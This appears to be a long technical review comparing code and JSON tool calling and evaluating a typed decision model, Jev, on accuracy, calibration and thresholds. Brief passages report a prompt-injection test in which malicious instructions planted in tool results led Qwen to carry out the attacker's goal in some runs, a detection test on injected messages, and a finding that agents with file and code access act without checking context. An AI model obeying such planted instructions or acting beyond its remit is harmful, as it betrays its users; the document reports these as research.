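Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, introduced its own version, called Code Mode, in September 2025. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software tools. Varda and Pai explain in *Code Mode* that the software turns every tool into a TypeScript function and gives the model just one tool, which runs TypeScript in a sealed environment. They argue that models write code better than they make tool calls because training data contains millions of real programs but few tool calls, most of them contrived. Their post gives no benchmark results.

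The gap may depend on training, in which case a developer could close it by training a model on more tool calls. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this. Llama 2 13B, an open model, got 38.1% of single calls right in Python and only 8.5% in JSON. Commercial models did reasonably well in JSON, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained them for that format. A comparison of code with JSON therefore measures the model's training as well as the effect of the format.

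In November 2025, Anthropic gave an example in which code cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, or by 98.7%. This is the company's own figure for one illustration, and it doesn't measure accuracy. The reduction comes from loading only the tool definitions the task needs instead of loading them all, as was usual. Anthropic mentions that a search tool could also find the right definitions. A model could use such a tool without writing code.

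Code makes a bigger difference to how the results that tools return are handled. In another of Anthropic's examples, a model copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from a document store to a sales database. With tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. A script can copy it without passing it through the model. A script can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model only five rows. Anthropic warns that developers who run model-written code have to provide a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

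Cloudflare later applied the idea to its own services. Carey reports in *Code Mode* that giving a model access to an entire programming interface takes about 1,000 tokens, which is again the company's own figure. According to InfoQ (2026), the model gets only two tools, one to search the interface and one to run code against it. Cloudflare labels its Code Mode software experimental and advises caution in production.

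### Fourteen models on BFCL v4

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, measured the accuracy of 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. It used 309 requests from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of whether models call the right functions with the right arguments.

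In the JSON condition, each model received the function definitions and wrote ordinary tool calls. In the code condition, it received the same functions as Python stubs, which are placeholder functions with named and typed arguments, and wrote one script that called them. The software ran the script and stopped, so both conditions used the same number of model calls. An answer counted only if it included every required call with the right arguments, and a script that crashed scored zero.

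| Model | JSON | Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 87.7% | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% | +6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% | −26.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% | −19.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.7% | 68.3% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 76.1% | +4.6 |
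| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.3% | 55.0% | −24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 81.9% | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.1% | 80.3% | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% | +10.6 |

The paper's headline result is that code did at least as well as JSON on 11 of the 14 models. JSON's average across all 14 was still slightly higher, at 78.6% against 77.0% for code, because it won by large margins on the other three. Without those three models, code leads by 82.3% to 78.0%. Most scores have a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, and only code's gains on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and its three losses are clearly larger than that.

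Each function in this test just returned its own arguments, so Patel and colleagues measured whether models can write calls correctly, not whether they can use the results. The 309 requests came from the easier, single-turn part of the benchmark that Patil, Mao and Yan describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. They found that leading models already excel at single-turn calls but have more trouble with memory and long tasks.

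Patel and colleagues also ran three smaller tests. One used chains of 2 to 20 calls, in which each call needs the result of an earlier one. Because the functions returned no results, the model had to supply them. In one task, the script called a function for the circumference of a circle, computed 2 × π × 7 itself, and passed 43.98 to the next function. Code scored higher on six models, JSON scored higher on seven, and they tied on one. On the chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% with JSON and 73.1% with code, which contradicts the paper's statement that all five Anthropic models did at least as well with code in every additional test.

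Another test required many independent calls at once, as in the supplier example. With JSON, GPT-5 became less accurate once a task needed more than 13 calls, so thirty suppliers could be too many for it. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call in JSON lists of up to 70 but failed completely at 100, while its scripts made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such problem with JSON. Code also used fewer tokens than JSON above about 26 calls.

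The last test added irrelevant functions until the model had 128 to choose from. Code's average accuracy rose by 5.5 points and JSON's fell by 2.3. The paper presents this as a sign of code's robustness, but code had started 11 points lower, and JSON still led on average with all 128 functions, by 81.3% to 78.1%.

### Faults at the boundary between formats

The three models that did badly with code in the main test all wrote a backslash and the letter n where a script needed a line break, so Python rejected any script longer than one line. Patel and colleagues attribute this mistake to the models' generation, but GPT-5.4 Mini makes it and GPT-5 Nano, which came out seven months earlier, doesn't.

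The test set-up may have contributed. The prompt told models to put the whole program in quotation marks inside an operating-system command, where line breaks are easy to get wrong. In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), which passed scripts to a tool that runs Python, the same version of GPT-4o solved 68 of 70 map-analysis tasks with code and 60 with calls to a library of 40 typed functions. When writing code, it could read error messages, revise a failed script up to five times, and use whole geographical libraries instead of only the 40 functions. The comparison therefore favoured code, but it is still strong evidence that GPT-4o can write a script of several lines.

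Typed input can suffer from a similar fault. Microsoft's *Don't rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) describes a test of two versions of an invented command-line program, which users control by typing commands. Each model had to configure two linked services with more than 30 values. One version took flat arguments such as `--replicas 3`, and the other took a nested JSON record. Five models tried each version five times. All 25 attempts with flat arguments were correct, compared with 20 of 25 with JSON, and the JSON attempts cost 4 to 11 times as much because models kept retrying.

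All the JSON failures came from two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and MAI-Code-1-Flash. In its three failed attempts, Haiku wrote correct JSON but couldn't pass the quotation marks through PowerShell, the command line that the models used on Windows. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, JSON cost nine times as much as flat arguments on PowerShell but only 1.5 times as much on Bash, the usual command line in the Mac test. Both versions of the program were typed, and the same code checked their input. The result is a good reason not to pass JSON through a command line, but it isn't evidence against ordinary tool calls, which don't go through one.

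Hugging Face's *CodeAgents + Structure* (May 2025) reported a test that combined the two formats. Hugging Face's earlier software asked for Python inside a Markdown block and then tried to extract the code. The new version used constrained decoding to force the model to write a JSON record with two fields, `thoughts` and `code`. Success rose by 2 to 7 points on average for most capable models.

Hugging Face credits both easier extraction and the reasoning that now has to come before the code. Easier extraction probably contributed little. Of the 15,724 runs Hugging Face recorded, 2.4% had an extraction error in the first step. Those runs succeeded 42.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the rest. If fixing the error had brought them up to 51.3%, overall success would have risen by only 0.2 points. Fixing errors in later steps may add to this gain, but the reasoning field probably matters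 more, as it did in Fan's tests on mathematics.

The schema still doesn't check what the `code` field contains. A small Mistral model filled it with a search command followed by a stray quotation mark and comma, which made a valid record containing invalid Python.

### Code that relies on types

The functions in most of these tests have typed arguments, so the code condition already includes types. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how much a program also depends on the model knowing what its tools return. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, logs and calendars. The tools returned real data, and Rai scored each run by checking the final state of the simulated systems instead of the model's account of what it had done. Three open models attempted 119 tasks in each condition.

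In one code condition, the stubs described each result, including the names and types of its fields. In the other, they stated only that the result was a record or a list.

| Model | JSON calls | Code, results not described | Code, results described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

A model that makes one tool call at a time sees each result before deciding what to do next, while a script has to handle results the model hasn't seen. The supplier script, for example, crashes if a quote's price field is called `unit_price` instead of `price`. Without the descriptions, code did far worse than JSON on Gemma and Nemotron. With them, it did better on all three models, although Gemma's gain of 2.5 points could be chance. Code with descriptions also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than JSON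 calls.

Rai wrote the descriptions by hand and refined them on similar tasks, so descriptions that software generates may help less. Some interfaces don't provide any. In Varda and Pai's example, the inputs have types, but the outputs can contain anything.

Rai also tested the two kinds of model together. A small typed decision model answered a yes/no question about each tool, and the code-writing model then saw only the selected tools. Over 238 tasks, success rose from 87.8% to 94.5% for Gemma and from 52.9% to 67.6% for Nemotron, but fell from 99.6% to 98.3% for Qwen. On Rai's main measure, which also subtracts points for tokens and time, none of the differences was statistically significant. Selecting the tools took about 1.6 seconds.

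The decision model could choose only from candidates that a search step had found. In a ten-task trial with 2,000 tools, that search often missed a tool the task needed. The code-writing model then kept requesting more tools, and the average task took 223 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for code without the decision model. Limiting these requests cut the average to 16 seconds.

### Simpler choices in place of JSON

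JSON calls may not represent typed output well. In *Natural Language Tools* (2025), the model writes YES or NO beside each tool in a list, and ordinary software makes the calls. Across ten models, this raised accuracy from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5%. An independent replication on 14 models in 2026 found a similar gain, from 47.4% to 62.3%. The most capable models benefited less, and some did worse. This fits the training explanation, since their developers had optimised them for structured calls.

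The method has the model answer YES or NO for each tool, which is a narrower answer than a JSON record and much closer to what Jev returns. So despite its name, the method doesn't show that free text works better than types. It also tests only the choice of tool, and choosing a refund tool is easier than choosing it and filling in the right order number and amount.

Programming assistants can benefit from more structured actions too. They often change a file by quoting the exact text to replace, and the edit fails if the quotation doesn't match. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) tested an interface in which the model selects a unit of the program, such as a function, to read or replace. For capable models, this cut edit errors per task by 76% to 88%. The models still wrote code, but they used a typed interface to choose where it went.

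### What failed attempts do

Most of these experiments measure completed tasks, tokens and time, and give every failure the same score. A call that looks up the wrong supplier scores zero, and so does a script that orders thirty pumps instead of one. The second mistake is easier to make with code, because a script with a faulty condition can place all thirty orders before the model sees any output. A model that places orders one call at a time sees each confirmation and can stop after the first.

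A few studies looked at harmful behaviour, but they don't settle which format is safer. Rai planted malicious instructions in tool results for six tasks. Qwen carried out the attacker's goal in 14.8% of runs with JSON calls and 9.3% with code, a difference that could be due to chance. With the decision model in front, no attack succeeded, mainly because the tools the attacker wanted were no longer available.

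*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that running tools through code saves tokens and time but gives attackers many more ways to attack. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) recorded unsafe behaviour separately for each kind of tool. It found that file access and code execution magnify a model's errors of intent, because models often run commands or change files without checking the context.

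## Tests of typed decision models

All the models in those experiments except Rai's tool selector wrote text, so the results are little evidence of how often a model like Jev is right. Researchers and developers began testing Jev itself within days of its launch, partly because TypeSafe claimed that the model can't hallucinate.

### What "can't hallucinate" means

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false or invented as fact. Part of TypeSafe's claim needs no testing, because Jev can't return a value of the wrong type. Almeida calls type errors mathematically impossible and notes that one counterexample would disprove this.

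A valid value can still be false. A Hacker News commenter, whom paddo (2026) quotes with approval in *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, objected that Jev can produce "a completely wrong valid value". Neely (2026) argues in *TypeSafe AI Jev* that "no hallucinations" is close to true by definition once a model can only choose labels. Neely doesn't think this makes the design bad, and expects many companies to put a narrow decision model in front of a general one.

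TypeSafe AI also defends the phrase "Zero Hallucinations" on its website by pointing out that every decision comes with a confidence estimate, so software can act when confidence is high and pass the case on when it is low. This is a separate claim from the one about types, and it allows Jev to be wrong as long as its high-confidence decisions are rarely wrong.

In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, Islam (2026), a data engineer at the firm Verne, had Jev sort customer messages into 77 categories. Jev gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right, so about 13 of roughly 505 were wrong. That may be accurate enough for sorting messages, but no confidence threshold could have filtered out those 13 errors.

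Islam also describes a stress test posted on GitHub, in which Jev had to predict 400 rolls of a fair die. Jev chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19.0% of the time. A well-calibrated model would give each face about 17%. The test shows that Jev can assign a high probability to an answer even when nothing in the input supports it.

### TypeSafe's own evaluation

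According to paddo, TypeSafe evaluated Jev on its own workflows and compared the answers with the average of two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The claims that Jev is 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper come from the same evaluation.

A high score on this test means that Jev agrees with two larger models, which may themselves be wrong. If the reference answers to a set of yes/no questions are right 90% of the time and Jev agrees with 90% of them, Jev's own accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if every disagreement is Jev's mistake, and 100% if Jev disagrees exactly where the reference answers are wrong.

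Agreement can still be useful to know, since a company that already relies on GPT-6 Astra for a task may be happy with a much cheaper model that gives nearly the same answers. But agreement can't establish calibration, which depends on how often the answers are right. According to paddo, TypeSafe had published no calibration curve as of 19 September.

### Accuracy against known answers

The largest early test used public datasets with known answers. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent 346,009 requests from 37 datasets to Jev 1.13, for less than $10 in total. They work at the University of Bonn and other German institutions. They wrote one question template per dataset, tried it on 20 separate examples, and didn't change it after that. Jev did best when the answer depended on the general sense of a short text in a widely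 spoken language:

| Task | Options | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a text | 20 | 99.6% |
| Answer the harder school science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 3 to 5 | 97.7% |
| Decide whether a film review is positive (IMDB) | 2 | 96.5% |
| Identify what a user wants (CLINC150) | 151 | 89.5% |
| Identify what a bank customer wants (Banking77) | 77 | 79.7% |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another, in 18 mostly African languages (AfriXNLI) | 3 | 64.0% |
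| Name the emotion in a short message | 6 | 58.5% |

Some of these errors may be due to the datasets. For example, the emotion labels come from hashtags, and several of the 77 banking categories overlap.

Deußer and colleagues also ran the comparison that Goedecke wanted, between Jev and ordinary models that answer with one token. They gave the same requests to two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probabilities of the permitted answers after a single forward pass. Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets. It beat Qwen on 27, lost on nine and tied on one. Eleven of Jev's leads over Qwen were larger than the margins of error, and none of Qwen's were. This is good evidence that Jev's judgements are better than those of at least one capable open model in the same format, but it isn't conclusive, because TypeSafe hasn't disclosed its training data, which could include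 questions from these public datasets.

Larger models, and models that reason before they answer, are harder to beat. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Sol, which reasoned at a medium setting:

| Medical test | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 78.4% | 78.2% |
| Examination questions (MetaMedQA) | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Complex diagnoses (DiagnosisArena) | 59.8% | 82.4% |
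| Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 61.8% | 82.4% |

The last difference could be due to chance (adjusted P = 0.078), but the pattern fits TypeSafe's advice to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in seconds. The answer to a question about an abstract is usually in the abstract, whereas a difficult diagnosis requires weighing many findings.

Social scientists can use Jev for a simpler task, labelling large collections of text. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on 7,977 items from 18 tasks. They scored each model by macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for each label. F1 combines how often the model is right when it applies a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Jev scored lower than the best language model on 14 of the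 15 tasks in the main evaluation, by a median of 11.6 points.

The comparison is demanding because a different model could be the best of the 19 on each task. Jev did about as well as single models in its own price range. Its median score of 0.581 beat four of six inexpensive open models but not Gemma 4 31B (0.611) or Qwen3 235B (0.604). Labelling everything cost $0.21 with Jev and between $0.34 and $62.99 with the others.

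A November test, *OmniDecisionBench* (2026), covered images and a newer version, Jev 1.14, whose accuracy averaged 80.1% over 42 datasets. Jev ranked first on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, several points ahead of two general models that accept images. But when the models had to draw a box around an object, Jev succeeded 73.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% for Gemma and 87.3% for Qwen.

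### Measuring calibration

Accuracy alone doesn't tell a developer when to trust an answer. The usual measure of how well stated probabilities match results is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated probability, such as 0.6 to 0.7. In each bin, the tester takes the difference between the average stated probability and the share of right answers, then averages the differences, weighted by the size of each bin:

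ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. With unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

In Islam's test, Jev was right 79.5% of the time, and its average confidence was 88.1%. The answers with a confidence of 1.0 form one group, and the figures for all the others follow from the totals:

| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Average confidence | Right | Difference |
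|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41% | 100% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| Below 1.0 | 59% | about 80% | about 67% | about 13 points |

With these two groups, the ECE is 0.41 × 0.025 + 0.59 × 0.128 ≈ 0.086. A split this coarse can hide errors, because overconfidence in one part of a group cancels underconfidence in another. Islam reports the same ECE, 0.086, so almost no errors cancelled out here. Jev was overconfident across nearly the whole scale, and most of all in the middle. Answers to which it gave a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

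Small samples inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 0.80 confidence, the number of correct ones will typically differ from 80 by three or four, and the formula counts this difference as error. *TypedBench* (2026) therefore compares each model's ECE with the value a perfectly calibrated model would get on a sample of the same size. It cites an independent test in which Jev's ECE was about four times that value, too large a difference to be due to chance.

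#### Correcting the probabilities

A developer can often reduce the error without access to the model. Temperature scaling raises every probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Suppose Jev gives three options probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. With T = 2, the formula takes their square roots, about 0.81, 0.50 and 0.32. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. To choose T, the developer collects messages with known answers and finds the T that gives those answers the highest overall probability.

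Islam fitted a single temperature to 50 labelled messages and tested it on others, repeating this over 50 random splits. The median ECE fell by about a third, from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels, it fell to 0.058. The extra labels helped little because 50 are enough to estimate a single temperature, and no single temperature can correct the error that remains.

Temperature scaling also never changes which option ranks first, so Jev's accuracy on these messages would stay at 79.5%. It can't raise a probability of 0 either, because 0 to any positive power is still 0. Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0 in 6.2% of the messages (about 76). Software that falls back on Jev's second choice would get these wrong too.

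These zeros probably result from rounding. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) reports that Jev returns values to two decimal places, so a returned 0 could stand for 0.004. With 77 categories, though, even a uniform guess would give each category 0.013.

### Calibration on other tasks

Rafe and Das found the opposite error. They used Jev to extract facts from police reports of car crashes in Texas and compared its answers with human labels. Jev was underconfident, so the right correction made its probabilities more extreme. They used Platt scaling, which works on the logarithm of the odds:

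log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

On yes/no questions, temperature scaling is the special case where the intercept b is 0 and the slope a is 1/T. Rafe and Das measured a slope of 1.63. With that slope and an intercept of 0, an answer to which Jev assigns a probability of 0.80 would be right about 91% of the time.

Platt scaling cut the ECE on the crash reports from 0.0231 to 0.0069, though the first number is small enough that a company might accept it without correction. Rafe and Das estimate that a few thousand human judgements, about 3.4 hours of work per person, are enough to correct the more common variables in a collection of five million reports. They tested one state, one version of Jev and one set of questions, and they describe the claim that the correction would work elsewhere as a hypothesis.

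A developer who applied their correction to Islam's banking messages would make Jev's overconfidence worse. Deußer and colleagues call Jev's multiple-choice probabilities well calibrated, and *OmniDecisionBench* reports an average ECE of 4.5% for Jev 1.14, the lowest in its comparison. But broad averages can hide differences between datasets, and ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Islam agrees with another tester, Alex Molas, who advises treating Jev's outputs as good scores for ranking examples, but not as good probabilities.

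Better calibration doesn't always help in practice. On the medical examination questions, Jev had an ECE of 0.063, compared with 0.146 for GPT-6 Sol. Jev gave 52.9% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93.4% of those were right. But *Jev in Medicine* found that GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate when it answered a similar share of the questions, limited to those it was most confident about. To pick out the half of its answers most likely to be right, a model only has to rank them well. Calibrated probabilities help when a developer has no labelled examples and must assume that a stated probability of 0.9 is accurate.

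*Beyond Ranking* (2026) measured ranking and calibration separately in models that judged whether search results were relevant, with human assessors as the standard. None of the models gave calibrated probabilities before correction. Platt scaling on queries from 2019 brought the models close together, but most still had an ECE between 0.094 and 0.124, or about ten percentage points, on queries from 2021.

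The models still differed in how well they separated relevant from irrelevant results, as measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant result scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. The AUC was 0.861 for Jev, 0.878 for Perplexity's rival decision model and 0.766 for MiniLM, a small ranking model. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change the AUC because it keeps the scores in the same order. A developer can therefore use Platt scaling on labelled data to correct a model's probabilities, but not to improve its ranking.

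### Deciding which cases go to a person

If a review by a person costs c and a mistake costs L, the software should act alone when

p > 1 − c / L

This gives the threshold of 0.90 for the $2 clerk and the $20 mistaken refund. The rule assumes that p is calibrated. If it isn't, the developer has to find the threshold from examples:

1. Collect real messages, label them by hand, and set some aside.
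2. Run Jev on the rest and sort them by confidence, highest first.
3. Go down the list for as long as the share of right answers so far stays above the target.
4. Use the confidence at that point as the threshold, and check it on the messages set aside.

Islam found that, with a 95% accuracy target, the software could handle 58% to 60% of the banking messages without staff review. Out of 1,232 messages, it would handle about 727 alone, with about 36 mistakes, and leave about 505 for staff to read.

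A model can meet a target for average accuracy and still do poorly just above the threshold. The 41% of messages with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, so the top 59% would average 95% even if the other 18% were right only about 89% of the time. If a mistake costs $20, each message in that 18% has an expected loss of about $2.14, slightly more than the clerk would cost. A developer who knows the costs should therefore check accuracy just above the threshold as well as the average for everything above it.

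The number of labelled examples also matters. If 10 of 200 automated messages are wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could easily be between 2% and 8%. Fifty labels may be enough to fit a temperature, but they are too few to confirm a 95% target.

Jev's confidence value can also mislead a developer who reads it as a probability. For a question with K options, TypeSafe's documentation calculates it from the highest probability:

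confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence value is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if Jev is certain. With 77 options, a probability of 0.90 gives a confidence of 0.899, so the difference between the two hardly matters in Islam's test. With two options, the same probability gives a confidence of 0.80. A developer who sets a confidence threshold of 0.90 on a two-option question is therefore requiring a probability of at least 0.95.

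#### The default of 0.50

For yes/no questions, many developers treat any score above 0.50 as a yes. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that this can waste much of a model's performance. Deußer and colleagues found an example among 116 messages, some of which contained prompt injections. With a threshold of 0.50, Jev raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks. It scored an attack higher than a harmless message 98% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks, at the risk of some false alarms.

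Jev was also tested on detecting eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service. Choosing a threshold for each kind on separate examples raised its F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. Jev's judgements did not change, so a test that uses only the default threshold can badly understate what the model can do.

#### A queue of 9,081 products

paddo applied Jev to a real backlog. The author's own product, Pricogni, compares a shop's prices with those of its competitors, and had collected 9,081 doubtful matches between listings that nobody had time to review. Jev estimated the probability that each pair was the same product in the same pack size. The code accepted matches at 0.8 or above, rejected them at 0.2 or below, and left the rest for a person. The run cost $0.32 and took 13 minutes.

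| Outcome | Pairs | Checked by hand | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4,443 | 20 | All correct |
| Accepted | 1,952 | 20 | 18 correct, 2 arguable |
| Left for a person | 2,686 | 10 | 8 needed a person, 2 should have been rejections |

Jev cleared 70% of the queue at almost no cost. Most of the rejected pairs were different products from the same brand in the same size, such as a shampoo and the matching conditioner. All 20 of the rejections checked were correct, but that is too few to establish an error rate, as paddo recognises. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, or some 600 wrongly rejected pairs. The author also graded the results alone. So far, no other part of the product acts on Jev's verdicts.

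#### Passing hard cases to a larger model

The doubtful cases can go to a larger model before they go to a person. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was high and otherwise used Claude Haiku 4.5's. The combination scored 0.639 at 27% of the cost of using Haiku alone, which scored 0.622. A pair of models can beat its stronger member if the two make different mistakes and the weaker one's confidence tracks its accuracy fairly well. This result is probably the best evidence that Jev's confidence is useful, because the method works only if the confidence separates easy cases from hard ones.

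### Changes in wording and order

A threshold can stop working if the developer rewrites the question. *TypedBench* cites an independent test in which rewording changed accuracy by 33 points. *Beyond Ranking* suggests one way this can happen. Different wordings changed Jev's raw probabilities for search results, but the probabilities were nearly the same once each wording had its own correction. Rewording had mainly shifted the scale of the probabilities, which could push many answers across a fixed threshold even if their order hardly changed. Developers should therefore find a new threshold whenever they edit a question.

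The order of the options can also affect which cases a model fails. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested two versions of Jev on the same decisions with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but 27.3% to 28.5% more cases failed in at least one order than failed in the original order. If Jev failed on 200 of 1,000 cases in the original order, for example, about 255 would fail in at least one order. A developer who reorders the options could therefore break decisions that used to work without seeing a change in overall accuracy. The researchers found no general advantage for Jev over ordinary language models in this respect.

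### JevBench and the open reproductions

Programmers began to publish their own versions of Jev within days of the launch. Benchmark Heaven, a website that compares AI models, scored many of them on its own test, JevBench. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) gives results from 20 September for 21 systems on 534 decisions, of which 220 are hard. Each system gets a score from 0 to 100 for intelligence (mainly accuracy), calibration, speed and cost. The overall score is the geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four:

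| System | Intelligence | Calibration | Speed | Cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 83 | 83 | 52 | 75.4 |
| SemIf, an open reproduction | 86 | 73 | 84 | 59 | 74.7 |
| Laya, an open reproduction | 63 | 62 | 71 | 86 | 70.1 |
| openjev-sglang, an open reproduction | 89 | 77 | 77 | 36 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 90 | 78 | 28 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96 | 97 | 72 | 17 | 57.8 |

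Jev came first because it is fast and cheap. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both general models that write JSON, scored higher on intelligence and calibration. The geometric mean of those two scores is about 96 for DeepSeek, 93 for Luna and 86 for Jev. Jev got all of the easy decisions and 99.0% of the standard ones right, but only 74.1% of the hard ones.

The overall ranking is very sensitive to price. A service called classifier.dev, which runs on Jev, would have scored 84.8 if Benchmark Heaven had ranked it. It matches Jev on intelligence and scores slightly lower on calibration. Its lead comes almost entirely from its subscription price, which is about a twelfth of Jev's per decision if the customer uses the full allowance.

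Jev's lead over SemIf also depends on estimates. Benchmark Heaven estimated SemIf's cost and doubled its response time to imitate a busy commercial service. If SemIf's cost score rose from 59 to 62, it would take first place. SemIf uses a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights, so Jev's format and speed are evidently easy to copy, as Goedecke suspected. Jev's calibration is harder to match. SemIf scored ten points lower than Jev on calibration, and openjev-sglang, the best of the open reproductions, scored six points lower.

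Some reproductions are much weaker than their overall scores suggest. Laya reads at most 512 tokens per question, so it doesn't process the end of a longer input. Another, open-alternative-jev, got 72% of a set of yes/no questions right when "yes" came first and 21% when "no" came first. Guessing would give about 50%, so the order of the options seems to have affected its answers more than the questions did. Benchmark Heaven couldn't test one project's advertised model because the file wasn't available to download.

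### Documented limits

Besides counting, dates and arithmetic, TypeSafe warns in its documentation about long inputs that need close reading and problems that take several steps. Deußer and colleagues left mathematical and date-heavy tasks out of BIG-bench, the most varied collection in their test, so their overall results are little evidence of how well Jev does arithmetic. Results on the tasks they kept support the warning about close reading. Jev solved 35.0% of the short mystery stories. In texts that switched from a human author to a machine, it located the switch 32.2% of the time.

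Jev's results on MMLU, a large set of examination questions, seem to contradict the warning about arithmetic. Many of the questions require calculation, and Jev answered these more accurately than the rest. Both open models did worse on them. Perhaps the questions were in Jev's training data. Deußer and colleagues ruled out shallow memorisation, but not the possibility that Jev had memorised questions together with their answers. Until somebody tests Jev on new calculations, it is safer to rely on the documentation than on this result.

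Expert judgement is another weak area. When Deußer and colleagues tested whether models could identify clauses in German consumer contracts that were void under German law, Jev's F1 was only 0.204. Fewer than one clause in twenty was void, which makes the task hard for any model. Qwen identified none of the void clauses at the default threshold.

Jev also has trouble recognising questions it shouldn't answer. In the medical test, it seldom chose "I don't know", even when that was the correct option. It did better with CLINC150, where one of the 151 options is for requests outside the system's scope. Jev recognised 77.6% of those requests and assigned the rest to categories where they didn't belong. When it chose the out-of-scope option, it was right 94.1% of the time.

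The weaknesses are more serious when a program calls Jev repeatedly and each answer affects the next question. Deußer and colleagues had Jev choose every move in several text games. In blackjack, where a player can judge each hand separately, it made the best choice 90% of the time. It completed only 35% of the household tasks in the game ALFWorld, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and often repeated actions that had just failed. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into holes. Getting around a hole sometimes requires stepping away from the goal, which Jev almost never did. The surrounding program could stop the repetition by removing a failed action from the list of options, but it would need its own search algorithm to find the way around a hole.

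## Evidence on checking programs that models write

The best argument for generated code is that a developer can read a program, test it, check its types or prove things about it before relying on it, and the program then does the same thing every time. For example, a code-generating model can write the search algorithm that Jev needs in FrozenLake, and a developer can test it on thousands of grids. A developer cannot inspect a single score from Jev, such as 0.93, in this way, and can only compare many scores with the truth to estimate how often Jev is wrong.

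### How far the argument holds

The first half of the argument applies to a program that a model writes once and a company uses many times. If the model writes a new script for each customer, nobody has time to read them all, so only automatic checks are practical. A script also does "the same thing every time" only if its inputs and surroundings stay the same. It might read the clock, call a payment service that is down, or use a library that changed overnight. If it calls Jev, its results also depend on Jev's answers.

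The second half is true of most judgements, and a developer can calculate the resulting uncertainty. If Jev errs independently on each message with probability p, the chance of seeing no errors in n labelled messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on 3,000 messages therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. Even that holds only if future messages resemble the labelled ones, whereas a proof covers every input. A developer who corrects a script's handling of leap years can also add a test that fails if the mistake returns. When Jev misjudges a message, the developer can't correct Jev itself and can only reword the question or add a rule around it.

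However, an exact check is possible only if somebody can specify the right answer. A script that searches for phrases such as "money back" is readable and repeatable, but the company still has to label messages and count how many refund requests the script recognises, as it would with Jev. Conversely, a few lines of code could check every typed answer to the cup problem, although that code would also make the model unnecessary.

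### Compilers and type checkers

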